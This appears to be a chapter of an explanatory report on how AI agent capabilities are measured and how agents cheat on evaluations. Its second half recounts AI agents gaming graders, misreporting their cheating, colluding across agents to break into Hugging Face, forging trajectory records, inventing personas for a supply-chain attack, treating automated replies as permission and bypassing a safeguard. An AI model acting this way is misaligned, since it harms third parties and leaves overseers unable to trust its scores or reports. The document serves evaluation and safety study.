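METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and, in the second half of its title, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the tests to measure more capable models, but estimated human times remain a source of error, so the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is best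 taken as a rough indication.

### One model with three horizons

Even a good set of tasks gives no clear answer if the evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden code. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

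| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

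Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

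METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Anyone who quotes 11.3 hours as the model's horizon should therefore also mention the scoring rule. The standard rule is the best choice for comparing models, as long as METR detects most of the cheating, but the estimate it produces could be dangerously low for judging the worst a model might be capable of.

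### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

METR's tasks mostly involve code, while OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long tasks in ordinary desktop work across several applications. A typical task in the original OSWorld took about 30 actions, whereas the median task in the new version takes a person about 1.6 hours. For example, an agent might have to collect invoices from an inbox, enter them in a spreadsheet, find the ones that don't match the orders and write a report on them.

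Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that gets everything right except one invoice scores zero, the same as an agent that never opens the inbox. Dong and colleagues note that newer benchmarks for long tasks have begun to report partial credit separately.

The two scores can differ widely. If an agent completes two of ten tasks and gets 65% of the way through each of the other eight, it scores 20% counting only completed tasks and (2 + 8 × 0.65)/10, or 72%, with partial credit.

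The OSWorld 2.0 paper gives a score of 20.6% on the benchmark, while OpenAI has published a score of 72.6%. These scores can't be compared directly, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, partial-credit rule, step limit and scaffold.

The score for complete tasks is more useful to a company that wants to hand over a whole job, because partial credit can overrate an agent that does the easy parts and then sends a faulty report to a client. But partial credit can give an earlier warning of risk. An agent that completes 90% of a dangerous task may need only a little help from a person to finish it, and a pass-or-fail score would not show this.

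METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't rely on pass-or-fail scoring. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, at a cost of about $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the weakest models' apparent gains were due to chance. The human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. But unlike METR's main task set, the method has no fixed ceiling, because participants can keep looking for improvements.

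### Are the tasks too clean?

Critics of the time horizon mostly object to the kind of work it covers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program can grade every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

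METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It also warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

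If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection about the human sample therefore weakens claims such as "this model can do a week of work" more than it weakens the trend. The trend would be wrong if the factor were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because METR has measured fewer of the long ones.

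METR responded to the objection about unrepresentative work by applying its method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The study covers benchmarks on subjects including self-driving and computer use, although much of the data is less robust. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't imply the same horizon in bookkeeping.

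The objection to 50% reliability is that nobody would employ a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a similar trend. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The real figure could be very different, but it is almost certainly far below 12 hours.

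Data from inside AI companies now provide a check on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October 2026 completed 46% of the company's research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. By comparison, the curve for Opus 4.6, an older model, on METR's tasks predicts a success rate of about 70% for a three-hour task. Success at OpenAI also depended on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

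Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. Naam says an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. Even after dividing by ten, the estimates would be three to four times as long as his figures.

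This is good evidence against reading METR's horizon as the length of task an agent can do in a real job. The evidence that real progress is slow is weaker. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. But OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At these lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

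Work is hardest to test when nobody can easily check the result. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, who led the HAL study described earlier, as welcoming such open-ended tests. These tests matter for any forecast that AI will soon do research by itself, because research includes choosing good questions.

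### A long horizon and safe conduct

A time horizon measures what an agent can do, not how it behaves. A short horizon can support a safety argument, because a model that can't keep a long project going probably can't carry out a plan that requires one, even if it tried. A long horizon removes this argument but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

The tests also reward some behaviour that would be risky elsewhere. Few tasks penalise mistakes, so an agent can keep trying things until something works. In a company's live systems, one of those attempts might permanently delete data. τ-bench repeats short tasks, which measures how often an agent fails, but not how much harm a failure does in the middle of a week's work.

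METR said it focused its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expects alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend, to matter more as capabilities grow. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared. It found this partly reassuring because catching this behaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if a later model appeared to behave much better, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

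## Agents that exploit the grader or act outside the task

An agent can get a passing score without doing its task, either because the grader fails to detect poor work or because the agent exploits a flaw in the grader. Agents can also take actions nobody asked for, whatever their score. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test's grader worked.

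### Three refunds with the same score

Suppose again that an agent has to refund a broken kettle and the grader accepts any new £38.00 refund in the shop's database.

| What the agent does | Grader | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the order number and refunds another customer's £38.00 order | Pass | The grader is too lenient |
| Finds the grader's script and writes a fake refund record that satisfies it | Pass | The agent exploits the grader |
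| Gets an error from the refund tool, searches the manager's email for a password and issues the right refund | Pass | The agent acts outside the task |

A stricter grader would reject the wrong order and the fake record, but its result wouldn't show which was an honest mistake. It would still pass the agent that searched the manager's email, because the right customer got her money. To separate these cases, an evaluator has to check the trajectory for what the agent opened, ran and changed. If the trajectory includes the reasoning the model wrote before acting, the evaluator can also see whether the agent was trying to issue the refund or to raise its score.

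### Answers within the agent's reach

Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could get a perfect score on SWE-Lancer by overwriting the benchmark's tests, but this isn't evidence that any published score was obtained that way.

KernelBench has both an accidental flaw and an exploitable one. It asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and checks them on randomly generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these inputs covered too few cases, which inflated scores by 31 percentage points. Suppose a kernel should turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If the test uses only negative numbers, a faulty kernel that always returns zero will pass, even if the model that wrote it had no information about the test.

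KernelBench could be exploited because it left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. An agent might write a program that does this deliberately or because of a bug. The finished code may look the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to check how the agent arrived at it.

If a SWE-bench agent copies the human fix from the repository's later history, its patch passes every test and is good code, so even a careful reviewer of the patch would find nothing wrong. The agent's commands would show that it had opened the later changes. Developers often read a project's history while fixing a bug, so an agent may find the fix by accident, but searching for changes made after the date of the issue is much harder to excuse.

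### How often agents cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often agents cheat in its hacking tests. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) quotes AISI's definition of cheating, which is an action that is out of scope or against the rules and reaches the goal by a route the task should not allow. This covers both exploiting a grader and attacking a system outside the test.

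All five models in the published results cheated, although AISI had not prompted them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 475 runs, so its 95% interval is about 11% to 17%, which includes the rates of the other two OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. It also says the label "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

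Asking agents whether they cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. When AISI asked models this after testing, the models gave the wrong answer more than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so evaluators have to check actions as well as reasoning.

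CyberScoop describes a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat. Impossible tasks were also a major factor in what happened at OpenAI that month.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased one. Each task names a vulnerability in a piece of software, and the agent has to exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability was not exploitable. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store.

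OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 trajectories and more than 70,000 messages and files to work out what the agents had done:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the shared store. They began to leave messages there, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part.
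2. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task.
3. They didn't rely on this cheat, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their trajectories and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the cheat would have worked.
4. They spent days looking for ways to replace the target software, alter their own trajectories or tamper with the grading.
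5. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked.
6. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, and they succeeded in running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how to trick the scorer seemed a more important motive for the break-in than finding answers in Hugging Face's datasets, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026) in late July, had given the search for answers as the motive. The break-in itself fits either explanation, so the agents' reasoning and messages were needed to decide between them.

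The trajectories also show that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating. Over 90% of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the findings on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

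The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board and stayed on it, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so it shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, could not run the unreleased model themselves and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although the researchers say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

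### Attacks on real people during AISI's tests

AISI had a similar incident later that month, although no agent broke out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

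Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35, so Mythos 5 seems to have done this more often. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The agent proposed the code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

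Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. These errors can't explain all of the behavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

### The same attack in a simulation

In September, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out a similar attack in a simulation that touched no live systems. The GPT-6 Astra it tested was an early version, again with its classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

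These rates count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as on how often it starts an attack. If two models started attacks equally often, the more capable one would complete more of them. The difference between 29.2% and 6.3% therefore doesn't mean that Astra started attacks four to five times as often.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these attacks might not have happened with a real supervisor, who would presumably have said no. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

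Astra looks better in other tests of the same models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a company's live systems. Astra's rate was less than 0.1% on that test and 29.2% on AISI's. These results are compatible because AISI built its simulation around a situation that had already led to an attack. Neither figure measures how often Astra would misbehave in an ordinary job.

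### How evaluators respond

**Isolating the grader and the agent.** Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the correct answers completely out of the agent's reach and removing everything left over from earlier tasks. They also recommend writing a program that solves each task, which would reveal impossible tasks before an agent attempts them. After its incident, AISI began requiring a reason for giving agents internet access, and it is adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

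Isolation can still fail. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, no planted weaknesses and no internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that an error in the network's setup let agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

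Finding errors in a network is the skill the test measures, so it is hard to call this cheating. But because of the error, the result shows only that the two models can take over such a network once they can reach its internal systems, not that they can reach those systems from outside. AISI published the error with the result and plans to test the two starting positions separately.

**Reviewing trajectories.** After four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched its stored trajectories for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The search could have missed incidents whose signs its designers did not anticipate.

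Reviews also need to happen while agents are running. OpenAI dates the first unexpected messages between its agents to May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on others. At AISI, unsanctioned activity had gone on for three days before general security monitoring flagged it, because nobody was watching the agents themselves. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

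Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol for careful review, or roughly $300 for each trajectory in their collection.

**Scoring side effects.** A grader can fail an agent for changes the task didn't call for, as AppWorld's database comparison does. This works only for systems the grader can inspect. For example, comparing the simulated network before and after AISI's July runs would have missed the messages to real people.

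**Reporting scores with and without cheating.** Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 14 pass by cheating and 36 fail. The evaluator can report three scores:

- 50/100 = 50% if cheating counts as failure
- 50/(100 − 14) = 58% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out
- (50 + 14)/100 = 64% if cheating counts as success

METR did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons. If reviewers miss seven of the 14 cases of cheating, the first score rises from 50% to 57%.

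### When agents recognize a test or alter the record

AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results on Astra. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better than it would in real use because it is being watched, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

It is difficult to hide the signs that an agent is in a test environment. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs tests. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

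Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company under such instructions still causes harm, but the attack is weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack one. In AISI's July runs, the evidence is mixed on when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real.

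A trajectory can itself be unreliable. During the July incident, agents found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such forgeries in at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of those they had. All of them were small tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. The forgeries were meant to fool the scorer, and the agents showed no sign of trying to fool people, though the same method would work on both. The investigators could learn so much from the agents' reasoning because the agents generally didn't try to disguise it, but evaluators can't count on later models being as open.

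### Badly designed tests or risky agents?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was more surprised by AISI's setup than by its agents. He considers it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and the classifiers off attacked real targets. Much of the evidence supports this view. Both July incidents involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI's agents shared a channel they shouldn't have had, and AISI's agents had no clear rule about the internet. Better tests would probably have prevented most of what happened.

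Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, gives more weight to how the agents behaved. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, she calls the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot". Poor design can explain why an agent had the opportunity to do harm, but not why agents went ahead after recognizing that an attack was unethical, or why one agent refused while hundreds joined. Some of AISI's agents attacked real people even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

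It makes sense to treat these cases as defects in the test when interpreting a benchmark score, because the score is wrong whatever the agent's reasons were. Cotra's reading is stronger for deciding whether to trust an agent with real work, because companies also give unclear instructions, set impossible deadlines and leave passwords where they shouldn't be. An agent that responds to an impossible task by attacking someone else's systems is dangerous in a company too, even if such cases are rare.

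The cause of the behaviour partly determines how far it extends beyond tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training rewarded agents for getting a passing score by any means, fixing one benchmark would not remove that tendency. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover training, so it could not determine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour.
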